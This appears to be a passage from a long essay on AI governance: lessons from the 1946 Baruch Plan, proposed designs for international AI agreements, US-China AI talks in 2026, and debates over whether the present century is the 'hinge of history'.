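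Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power, doubt that institutions contributed much to international order. Some of them think order comes from states balancing against whoever threatens them, and they expected NATO to weaken once the Soviet threat was gone. Others think a dominant state creates order, which lasts as long as the state stays dominant. Ikenberry's best evidence against both views comes from the 1990s, when NATO survived and neither Europe nor Japan formed an alliance against the United States, although the American lead over its nearest rival was the largest in three centuries. Realists can reply that the lead was too large for anyone to oppose, or that Washington used its wealth to keep its allies content.

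The United States was by far the strongest Western country throughout, so its alliances cannot show which of the two explanations is right. The veto in the United Nations Security Council is a better test. Britain and France have kept theirs since 1945, although both have lost their empires and much of their relative power, while India still has none. Changing the rule requires the consent of all five countries that benefit from it. Realists could answer that powerful states ignore the Council when the stakes are high. Even so, the Council has outlasted the balance of power that produced it.

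In *Reflections on After victory* (2019), Ikenberry reconsidered his theory in light of the Iraq War, China's rise and what he calls the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the post-war order. A leading state that can do such damage after a change of president has not bound itself very tightly to that order. Power seems to explain why other states had to come to terms with Washington in 1945, and institutions help explain why those terms lasted as long as they did.

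### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed to give up the atomic bomb, which no other country had. The proposal grew out of a report that a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed in March, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer among its advisers. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the report called for a United Nations Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and do all the dangerous nuclear work itself. Countries could still run civilian reactors.

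The committee did not think inspection would be enough. Making reactor fuel and making material for a bomb involve many of the same steps, so inspectors would have to guess what a country intended. If the Authority alone were allowed to mine uranium, any national mine would be a violation, whatever the country meant to do with the ore.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and he toughened it. Under his version, private companies would keep the mines, violators would face swift punishment that might include atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to block the punishment. On 14 June, Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

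The main difficulty was the order of the steps. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and end with the transfer of American bombs, and the United States could keep making bombs in the meantime. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union would have to show its only two cards before the United States decided whether to keep playing. The two cards were American ignorance of Soviet uranium and of Soviet scientific progress.

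Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them all within three months. They would consider how to make sure everyone obeyed only after that, according to OSTI's *International Control*. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. The United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb, so each side's plan required the other to make an irreversible concession first.

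Much of the argument that followed was about the veto, which probably mattered less. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a country broke the treaty and started making bombs, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise. Time reported that even Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, all firmly opposed to Moscow, disliked this inflexibility.

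On 30 December the Commission voted ten to none to adopt a report based on the plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the contemporary newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, which in March 1947 asked for a second report. Talks continued with little hope of agreement, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

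The two sides probably could not have agreed. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes papers from his files showing that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. This may have been a response to public pressure rather than a real concession, since the Soviet delegation had been losing the public argument by seeming to oppose inspection. Forty years later, Gromyko was "certain that Stalin would not have given up" his own bomb.

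American leaders were not much more committed. Many thought their nuclear monopoly would last for years and help them in other negotiations. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, guessed that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to catch up. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had estimated about four years, which was almost exactly right.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that each of several causes would have prevented agreement on its own, and that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets for American bombers, and some American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had atomic weapons. Agreement might have required Stalin's death in 1945, or a much more equal balance of power. Even a signed treaty could have failed, because the Acheson–Lilienthal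 report relied on treating reactor fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb, which later proved impossible.

Neither government came close to accepting the other's terms, so the Baruch Plan was not a near miss in Capoccia and Kelemen's sense. The physicist Niels Bohr may have seen a better opportunity in 1944, when he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the Manhattan Project and start negotiating before anyone had a bomb. The United States had no monopoly to give up then. However, Stalin already knew about the project from his spies and might have used the offer to learn more.

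### Why a chance to agree on AI might be short

Governments seldom accept burdensome limits on a technology before they have seen what it can do. Hiroshima made the danger of atomic weapons obvious, but there may be no comparable demonstration of AI's danger until after governments have had to decide whether to limit it. By the time there is one, one country may be so far ahead that it sees no need for an agreement. The best chance for an agreement would come after there is convincing evidence of danger but before it is clear which country will win. If the winner became clear first, there might be no such period.

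Whether the leader accepts limits depends heavily on its expectations. In the two-period example, it accepted them because it expected to decline. If AI instead allowed it to take 80 in the second period and leave the others nothing, domination would be worth 140, and the leader would refuse a deal worth 110. A division of 75 to 25 would still benefit both sides, but the commitment problem would remain, because nobody could hold the leader to that division in the second period.

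Uncertainty about who would win a race makes agreement easier. Suppose that two countries each value half the world's resources 90 per cent as much as all of them, because extra wealth matters less the more a country has. If the loser gets nothing, an equal split is better for each country unless it is more than 90 per cent sure of winning. A country that is 70 per cent sure should still sign, so the two could agree even if one were visibly ahead. But if both are overconfident and each puts its chances at 95 per cent, neither will sign.

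Faster progress would also leave less time to negotiate. Two years of progress at today's pace would take about ten weeks at ten times that pace. Diplomats spent about three years negotiating the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons to expect AI to be harder to control than the bomb was. Private companies build it, it already has great commercial value, and outsiders cannot detect an advance in software as they can detect a nuclear test. Extra nuclear weapons also become much less useful once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas better AI might always be worth having. But today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and their interests are less completely opposed, which could make control easier.

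The history of arms control after 1949 is a good reason not to assume that there will be only one chance to build an international order. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a partial test ban in 1963, and limited some of their missiles in 1972. They made these agreements after the American nuclear monopoly had ended, partly because neither could expect to win the arms race outright. If the leading AI powers stay close in capability, they could have several chances, some of them after frightening accidents. The argument that there will be only one short chance depends on the possibility that somebody gains a decisive advantage.

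### What an agreement could look like

Most proposals for AI borrow from nuclear arms control. They differ mainly in who would be allowed to develop the most dangerous systems.

| Design | Who may develop the most advanced AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | Countries that already have it | They can keep racing one another |
| Verified limits | Nobody beyond an agreed limit | Better software makes the limit out of date |
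| International monopoly | One joint institution | Members may fight for control of it |
| Treaty enforced by AI | Whoever the treaty allows | All sides must trust the enforcer |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons pending disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build them in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Only four other countries have nuclear weapons today. A similar treaty on AI might suit the United States and China, but it would not stop a race between them. Countries without advanced AI might also see it as permanent subordination.

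Two proposals would apply limits to everyone. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty, based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, that would stop dangerous AI development worldwide by limiting computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe systems. Limiting computing power is sensible because inspectors can count chips and large data centres are hard to hide. But if software keeps doubling in efficiency every six months, the limit would have to fall to a sixty-fourth of its original level within three years to hold AI's abilities steady.

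Dafoe points out that arms control is especially difficult when a technology's military uses are hard to separate from its civilian ones. The Acheson–Lilienthal committee saw this problem with uranium, and inspectors would also face it with AI, because the same data centre can be used to serve a hospital and to design a weapon.

An international monopoly would avoid some of this by giving the dangerous work to one institution. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a Multinational AGI Consortium and a limit on the computing power anyone could use to train a system. The consortium closely resembles the Atomic Development Authority, whose planners wanted to spread its plants among several countries so that none would be left with an overwhelming share if it collapsed. If four countries each hosted a quarter of a consortium's chips, a host that seized its quarter would still face three times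 as much computing power elsewhere. Dividing the chips would not protect the model itself, since one thief could copy it.

AI systems might also enforce a treaty. The countries could jointly train a system to apply an agreed text, check it for hidden loyalties, and gradually give it control of enough weapons or computing power to stop violations. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could keep a set of values in force, which suggests why this is attractive. The enforcer would keep applying the treaty after power had shifted, so a declining country would not have to rely on its rival's promise.

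The handover would have to proceed in small steps. If each side gave up a tenth of its forces at a time, a side that cheated in any one round would gain at most a tenth of the total. This sequence is better than those in either 1946 plan, but it works only for things that countries can divide. A country cannot reveal the location of a secret data centre in stages, for example. And as long as nobody can rule out hidden loyalties in the system, governments would be staking their survival on something they could not fully check.

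*Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (MacAskill, 2026) proposes that governments agree in advance on a threshold for the start of an intelligence explosion, based on technical tests. Once a panel of experts confirmed that AI had crossed it, the United States would pause its most advanced AI development for a month and call an international convention. The agenda could include how to protect democracy once armies no longer need soldiers, who may claim resources in space, and what rights AI systems should have. Meeting at that point would leave time to prevent a catastrophe, and delegates could use advanced AI to help them think.

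A month is very little time to agree on an international order. The convention that drafted the United States Constitution took nearly four months, and its delegates came from only 12 states. The Bretton Woods conference of 1944 designed the post-war monetary system in three weeks, but British and American officials had been exchanging drafts for about two years beforehand. A one-month convention could probably succeed only if negotiators had nearly finished the treaties beforehand. A president who had promised to pause might also change course after learning that the country was winning, so the promise would be more reliable if Congress had written it into law.

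The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research organisation, suggests starting with a broader agreement. Its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would commit countries to share AI's benefits, deal with its global risks and make legitimate decisions about it together. Framework conventions usually leave the hard rules to later protocols, but these can follow quickly. Countries agreed in 1985 to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer and accepted binding limits two years later. In that case, though, a few companies made most of the harmful chemicals, and substitutes were expected soon.

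### How long it should last

In January 2026 Forethought published a series on an international project to develop AGI, including a paper on AGI and world government. The satellite organisation Intelsat is a useful precedent for such a project. Under its interim agreement of 1964, the United States, which had the best technology, held about 61 per cent of the votes. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's share at 40 per cent. Other countries could accept American control more easily because they expected to renegotiate it.

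An AGI project could use the same method, but its members would have to choose the expiry date carefully. If the agreement expired after one country had gained a decisive advantage, the others would have nothing left to bargain with. Intelsat's members did not face this danger because communications satellites could not give any country such an advantage.

The outcome if negotiators fail to agree on a renewal therefore matters more than the date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension and ran out in February 2026. For AI, it would make sense to let detailed rules, such as a limit on computing power, expire unless members renew them, because those rules will go out of date. Protections against one member seizing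 control should continue until nearly all members agree to change them. Voting shares are an intermediate case and could stay in force during a renegotiation, so that nobody would gain by walking out.

A joint project that succeeded might turn into a world government even if nobody had planned one, because it would control the technology that every army and economy depended on. Such a government could prevent wars between its members. If rival powers had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of fighting a ruinous war, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 39 per cent. But like any singleton, the government would have no foreign rivals to end or reform it if it governed badly. A 10 per cent risk of tyranny might be acceptable in exchange for peace if the tyranny would fall within a few generations, but it would be far too high if AI could keep the tyrants in power for millions of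 years.

Members could reduce this danger by giving the project narrow powers and keeping their own courts, police and a way to leave. Letting members leave is hard to combine with a strict ban, because a country that leaves can restart its own programme. A long notice period, with inspections until it ends, would at least give the others time to respond.

### Talks in late 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI but have not agreed to limit it. Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and China's state news agency announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). They also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

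The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two leaders preferred that term to "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes President Trump as intending to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", with the Department of Justice as the main safeguard. Xi called for AI to remain under human control. China has since described the dialogue as an "important pathway", according to a headline in The Express Tribune (2026).

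American aims became slightly more specific in November. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped to build a channel for warning of risks and to compare standards for testing models. On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. Washington had tightened its controls on AI chips just before the meeting, so it was trying to preserve its lead while negotiating, as it had in 1946.

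The United Nations has a broader membership but little power over AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel can assess evidence, much as the UN's climate panel does, and the dialogue gives smaller countries a place to speak. Neither can inspect a data centre or order a company to stop training a model.

None of this yet binds anyone by Ikenberry's standard, because no government has accepted a limit on what it can do with a lead in AI. The incident channel could still be useful preparation. Its first real test will come when one government must decide whether to report an embarrassing accident in its own country before the other finds out.

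## Whether the present period is pivotal

Most treaties lapse, most constitutions fall, and most wars leave little trace after a thousand years. A sceptic can therefore answer all four routes to a lasting outcome with a single objection, which is that the effects of what people do about AI will "wash out". The argument has three premises:

1. If civilisation survives, nearly all its value lies in the very distant future.
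2. The effects of almost any action fade long before then.
3. The effects of human extinction do not fade.

If all three are true, people who care about the very long run should try to prevent extinction and do little else.

Even effects that fade slowly can eventually become negligible. If 80 per cent of the difference an action makes survives each century, about 11 per cent is left after 1,000 years and less than a billionth after 10,000. The total effect over all time equals five centuries of the original difference. If civilisation could otherwise last a billion years, extinction would eliminate ten million centuries of it.

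Extinction is a less clear exception than it looks, because another species or aliens might eventually replace us. MacAskill estimates in Forethought's essay on persistent path dependence that someone who considers these replacements as good as humanity should value preventing extinction perhaps 75 per cent less.

People who count an AI takeover as a loss for the distant future already think that one civilisation can be lastingly worse than another, so a takeover isn't a special case. They could reply that all human futures resemble one another far more than they resemble a future run by AI. MacAskill answers that human futures could still differ enormously in value.

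### What has lasted so far

Religions are the best historical evidence against the objection. Garfinkel thinks choices about the major religions are probably the most prominent examples of lock-in, since their effects have lasted thousands of years. In 325, for example, the Council of Nicaea condemned the view that God had created Christ, and most churches still reject it. The bishops meant their doctrine to last, so in one sense they foresaw the direction of their influence, but they could hardly have known what people would do in the doctrine's name over the next 17 centuries.

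Other examples are scarce. MacAskill (2019) notes in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that John Adams, later the second president of the United States, thought the country's new institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years", a prediction it is still much too early to check.

Economists have found many subtler effects of the past. Nunn (2020), in *The historical roots of economic development*, reviews research on the historical causes of today's economic differences. An earlier survey, Nunn's *Historical Development*, concludes that culture and formal institutions both help these effects persist over very long periods. In a well-known study, Melissa Dell examined the parts of Peru where Spain forced men to work in silver and mercury mines from 1573 to 1812. Households there still consumed about 25 per cent less than those just outside these areas.

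The economist Morgan Kelly doubts many such findings, because neighbouring places tend to be alike for many reasons. If 100 districts fall into ten clusters of ten nearly identical neighbours, they hold about as much information as ten independent districts, but a standard test counts them as 100. This makes the t-statistic, which measures how far a result stands out from chance, about √10, or 3.2, times too large. A pattern with a one in three chance of arising by luck would then seem to have a chance of only about 1 in 600.

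To test how serious this is, Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* compared sets of pure noise in which nearby points had similar values. Standard tests misjudged the role of chance by several orders of magnitude. Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* then applied three simple checks for geographical trends to 25 studies from leading journals. The effects typically shrank by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. A later paper by Conley and Kelly (2024), also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, proposes a placebo test in which researchers replace the historical cause with spatial noise and see whether the noise "explains" the present just as well.

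An effect can be real even if it shrinks by half or is not statistically significant. But the original findings would do little to answer the objection even if they were all correct. If a fifth of a difference survived 400 years and it kept fading at that rate, only 0.03 per cent would be left after 2,000 years. Also, the officials who ran the Peruvian mines wanted silver and were not trying to shape how people would live there in the twenty-first century.

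### Why the future might settle down

MacAskill accepts that civilisation has always changed but denies that it must keep changing. Past changes had causes, such as the deaths of rulers and interference by rivals, and AI could remove many of those causes. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot eventually.

The comparison answers the claim that nothing lasts, but nobody at a roulette table can choose where the ball lands. People have leverage over the future only if they know which outcomes are better and how to make them more likely. This is hard to judge for some of the changes MacAskill expects. If people stopped ageing, for instance, bad rulers could stay in power, but everyone would also have longer to learn from their own mistakes.

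His argument about global dictatorship is stronger. People who seize total power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and a dictator never has to listen to opposing moral views. In a world with many centres of power, people could also find compromises between different ideals. These are good reasons to think that preventing a permanent dictatorship would improve the long-run future, even if we don't know what the best future looks like.

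In 2018, Garfinkel thought it fairly unlikely that people would soon make truly irreversible decisions about AI, even if progress was quite rapid.

### The hinge of history

In 2011 the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during the "hinge of history". MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, makes the idea more precise by measuring a time's influence by how much expected good someone can do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing it for later. Donors can use this measure to decide when to give. Money that earns 5 per cent a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a patient donor has reason to save unless the present offers unusually good opportunities.

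MacAskill then asks how likely it is that we are among the million most influential people who will ever live. He argues that, before considering any evidence about our own time, we should treat ourselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance is about 1 in 100 million.

Evidence can raise this probability. Its strength is its Bayes factor, the number of times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by the Bayes factor gives the odds afterwards. A 10 per cent probability means odds of 1 to 9, so getting there from 1 in 100 million takes a Bayes factor of

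(1/9) ÷ (1/100,000,000) ≈ 11 million.

| People still to come | Chance of being among the million most influential | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1,100 |
| 100 trillion | 1 in 100 million | 11 million |
| A trillion trillion | 1 in a million trillion | 110,000 trillion |

A medical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3. It would take 15 independent trials like that to reach a combined Bayes factor of 11 million. The case for AI as the hinge of history consists mostly of informal arguments about future events, and MacAskill sees no reason to give these arguments nearly that much weight.

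He also finds the conclusion that we live at the most important time ever "fishy". If someone deals a pack of cards in a jumbled order, we believe what we see, although that exact order had about a 1 in 10⁶⁸ chance. If the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, people who conclude that their own time is the most important should suspect a mistake in their reasoning. Suppose the prior is 1 in 100 million and one generation in 1,000 would reach this conclusion in error. A generation that reached it would then have at best about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right.

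People have believed before that they were living at a pivotal time. In the third century BC, Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill uses the remark to show how easily people overrate their own time, but the example is less clear than he suggests. Although the Qin dynasty fell about 15 years after it unified China, later dynasties kept reviving a unified empire until 1912.

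Very strong evidence is also more common than the comparison with medical trials implies. Seeing their lottery numbers printed in a newspaper can convince someone that they have beaten odds of many millions to one, because misprints are rare. Similarly, if civilisation has a long future, we clearly live early in history. MacAskill agrees that living early matters, because we all live on one planet and can reach one another almost instantly, and our resources are a large share of everything civilisation has. If the million most influential people were certain to be among the next 200 billion, each of those 200 billion people would have a 1 in 200,000 chance of being one of them, up from 1 in 100 million.

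Fast growth is another sign that our time is unusual. If the world economy grew by just 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, its output would reach 10¹⁹ times today's total for every atom in the galaxy, so growth must slow before then. People are more likely to invent whatever technology turns out to be decisive while growth is fast. MacAskill argues that anyone who sees at least a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time is one of fast growth should also see at least a 10 per cent chance that it falls within our 10,000-year period. Spread evenly over that period, 10 per cent is 0.1 per cent per century. In his 2019 post, he put the chance that ours is the most influential time at between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and called the range made-up and unstable.

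### Which prior to start from

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill changed the claim. Parfit thought our time decisive partly because humanity might not survive it, but MacAskill's version assumes that a vast number of people are still to come. If we don't know how many there will be, we have to average the chance of being influential over the possible populations. Averaging the populations first gives the wrong answer. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the 7.7 billion people in Mogensen's example are the last. The prior is then at least

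0.1 × 1 million / 7.7 billion ≈ 1 in 77,000,

which is 13 orders of magnitude above 1 in a million trillion.

The correction is right, but nearly all of the increase in the prior comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. The correction therefore supports the claim that we live at a time of unusual danger much more than the claim that AI will lock in values for trillions of later people. The prior is as low as before in the futures where those people exist.

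Toby Ord's reply does cover lock-in. In a comment on MacAskill's post, he points out that some events, including extinction and lock-in, prevent later ones of the same kind, so they are more likely to come early. Suppose such an event has not happened in n periods and its chance per period is unknown. A rule due to the mathematician Laplace puts the chance that it happens in the next period at

1 / (n + 2).

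Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so if each is equally likely to be the pivotal one, the chance that it is this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers to count lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive today, which raises the chance to around 5 per cent. Evidence with a Bayes factor of only about 2 would then raise it to 10 per cent.

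MacAskill objects that the answer depends on when one starts counting. Starting with the first farms, roughly 100 centuries ago, gives about 1 per cent, while starting three centuries ago, around the industrial revolution, gives 20 per cent. He adds that by the same rule, the first human should have assigned a 50 per cent chance to being the strongest person who would ever live. Ord replies that he would use the rule only when an early event rules out later ones, not for comparisons like this. His reply answers the objection about the strongest person, but the result still depends on the starting date.

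Ord and MacAskill are also estimating different things. Ord's 5 per cent is the chance that a decisive event happens, while MacAskill asks whether people alive now can do more to affect the future than people at any other time. If values became locked in through a process nobody could steer, Ord's decisive event would have happened, but people alive now would not have had that greater influence.

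The prior alone cannot settle the debate, because it depends so heavily on the method used to choose it. Someone who gives Ord's method a 10 per cent chance of being right and MacAskill's a 90 per cent chance would start with a prior of about 0.5 per cent, which is 500,000 times higher than 1 in 100 million. With that prior, good evidence about AI could make a real difference to the conclusion.

### Would later generations do better?

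MacAskill's second argument, which does not depend on the prior, is that people's ability to do good has grown over time, mostly because they know more. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could raise storms and that mice grew out of straw, and probably saw nothing wrong with slavery. Such a person would have done better to pass their money on to us than to spend it trying to improve the long-run future. If knowledge keeps growing, we should likewise pass our money on to later generations.

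Mogensen replies that the distinction between spending and investing is unclear. MacAskill counts winning over more altruists as an investment, but seems to count changing a society's values as spending. The trend also doesn't show that investing is better. If the good that people can do by investing has risen as fast as the good they can do by spending, their choice is no easier than it was in 1600.

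The argument also depends on later people still being free to use what we leave them. If AI allowed a regime to lock in its power in 2050, a fund set aside until 2200 would be spent too late. But the less we know about which outcomes are good, the more it makes sense to keep options open and learn, so MacAskill's point is still a reason for humility.

### Slow spread and sudden reactions

Even if the century is unusual, AI may not change it quickly. In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until about 40 years after the first power stations, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Likewise, after researchers invent a better AI system, companies have to build useful products with it, and customers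 have to change how they work.

Slow adoption would make it harder for anyone to turn a lead in AI into lasting control, and would give institutions time to correct mistakes. Hospitals and courts will probably adopt AI slowly. There is less reason to expect slow adoption in AI research, where the people building the systems are also their first users and face few rules. A government might also push AI into its police force faster than a market would. Lock-in is still possible if change is slow, since people could lose control of their institutions over decades.

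Jedlička agrees that society shapes technology but expects much more upheaval. People act on what they believe is coming, which is why a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. His term "social singularity" means a sudden break in society caused by people's expectations of superhuman AI, possibly before any such system exists. The break could speed up AI development, stop it or lead countries to take different paths. The English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 failed to stop mechanisation, but Jedlička thinks the skilled professionals AI threatens may organise better.

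If Jedlička is right, the decisive period could begin before AGI arrives, and people with no technical role could affect the outcome. It would also be harder to know which actions would help, because, as he notes, a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, or even permanently. He relies on historical analogies and social theory, which widen the range of futures worth considering but give little basis for judging how likely each one is.

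### Forecasts and what they measure

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved earlier and later with the news. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) describes how the first models that reasoned at length before answering made early dates popular at the start of 2025. By the end of the year, many people expected a longer wait than they had before those models appeared.

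The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was one of the more sceptical forecasters in December 2025, though he changed his mind in November 2026. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described himself as "moderately bearish" about the short term but "explosively bullish" about the long term. Companies were paying to train models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel, and he argued that this made little sense if AI would soon learn the way people do.

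MacAskill's 2025 essay relies on a longer-range forecast from the website Metaculus, which then put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. That left nearly a one in four chance that AGI would take more than 20 years, and a one in ten chance that it would not arrive this century.

None of these forecasts covers how much AGI would settle. MacAskill's estimate that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century comes closer. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds, which gives a variance of 2,500. To reduce that by a third, this century's events would have to move the chance of the good outcome from 50 per cent to about 79 or 21 per cent, a large shift that would still leave the outcome far from settled.

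MacAskill's estimate is in tension with his earlier doubts about the hinge of history. Expected reductions in variance over separate periods can't add up to more than the original variance, so at most two later centuries could each reduce it as much as this one. Ours would then be among the three centuries that settle the most, out of the millions that may lie ahead. MacAskill could still deny that we are among the most influential people, because a great deal can be settled in a century without anyone being able to steer the outcome. But anyone who accepts the estimate can no longer treat this century as a random draw from all of history.

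### Do short timelines mean more leverage?

People who expect AGI soon often conclude that they should concentrate on that possibility, because few others are prepared for it and the danger of an AI takeover would be greater. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that MacAskill wrote with Mia Taylor in January, disputes this. The note uses "leverage" for the impact someone can expect to have if AI arrives at a given time, leaving aside how likely that time is. For work against takeover, this is

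reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future without a takeover.

The second factor is easy to forget. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated it for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. They used a scale on which 1 is close to the best possible future.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
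| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both rate 2035 highest. If automation came by 2027, a small group would be more likely to seize power, and people might lock in their values too hastily. They think that by 2045, China and other authoritarian states would be more likely to lead in AI. They call the figures guesses and admit that on a different day they might have ranked 2027 first.

Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by 2 percentage points in the 2027 scenario but only 1 point in the 2035 scenario. On Taylor's figures, the work is worth 2 × 0.21 = 0.42 in the 2027 scenario and 0.27 in the 2035 scenario, so the researcher has more leverage if AI comes early. But if the researcher thinks 2027 is only half as likely as 2035, the 2027 figure falls to 0.21, and preparing for 2035 is better.

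MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers who can start at once may well have the most leverage in the 2027 scenario. Donors probably have more in the 2035 scenario, because new organisations need time before they can use large sums well. Other people work on improving the future if humans stay in control, for example by preventing coups. Their work helps only if humans do stay in control, which MacAskill and Taylor consider more likely when the world has longer to prepare, so they tentatively advise these people to plan for dates closer to 2045.
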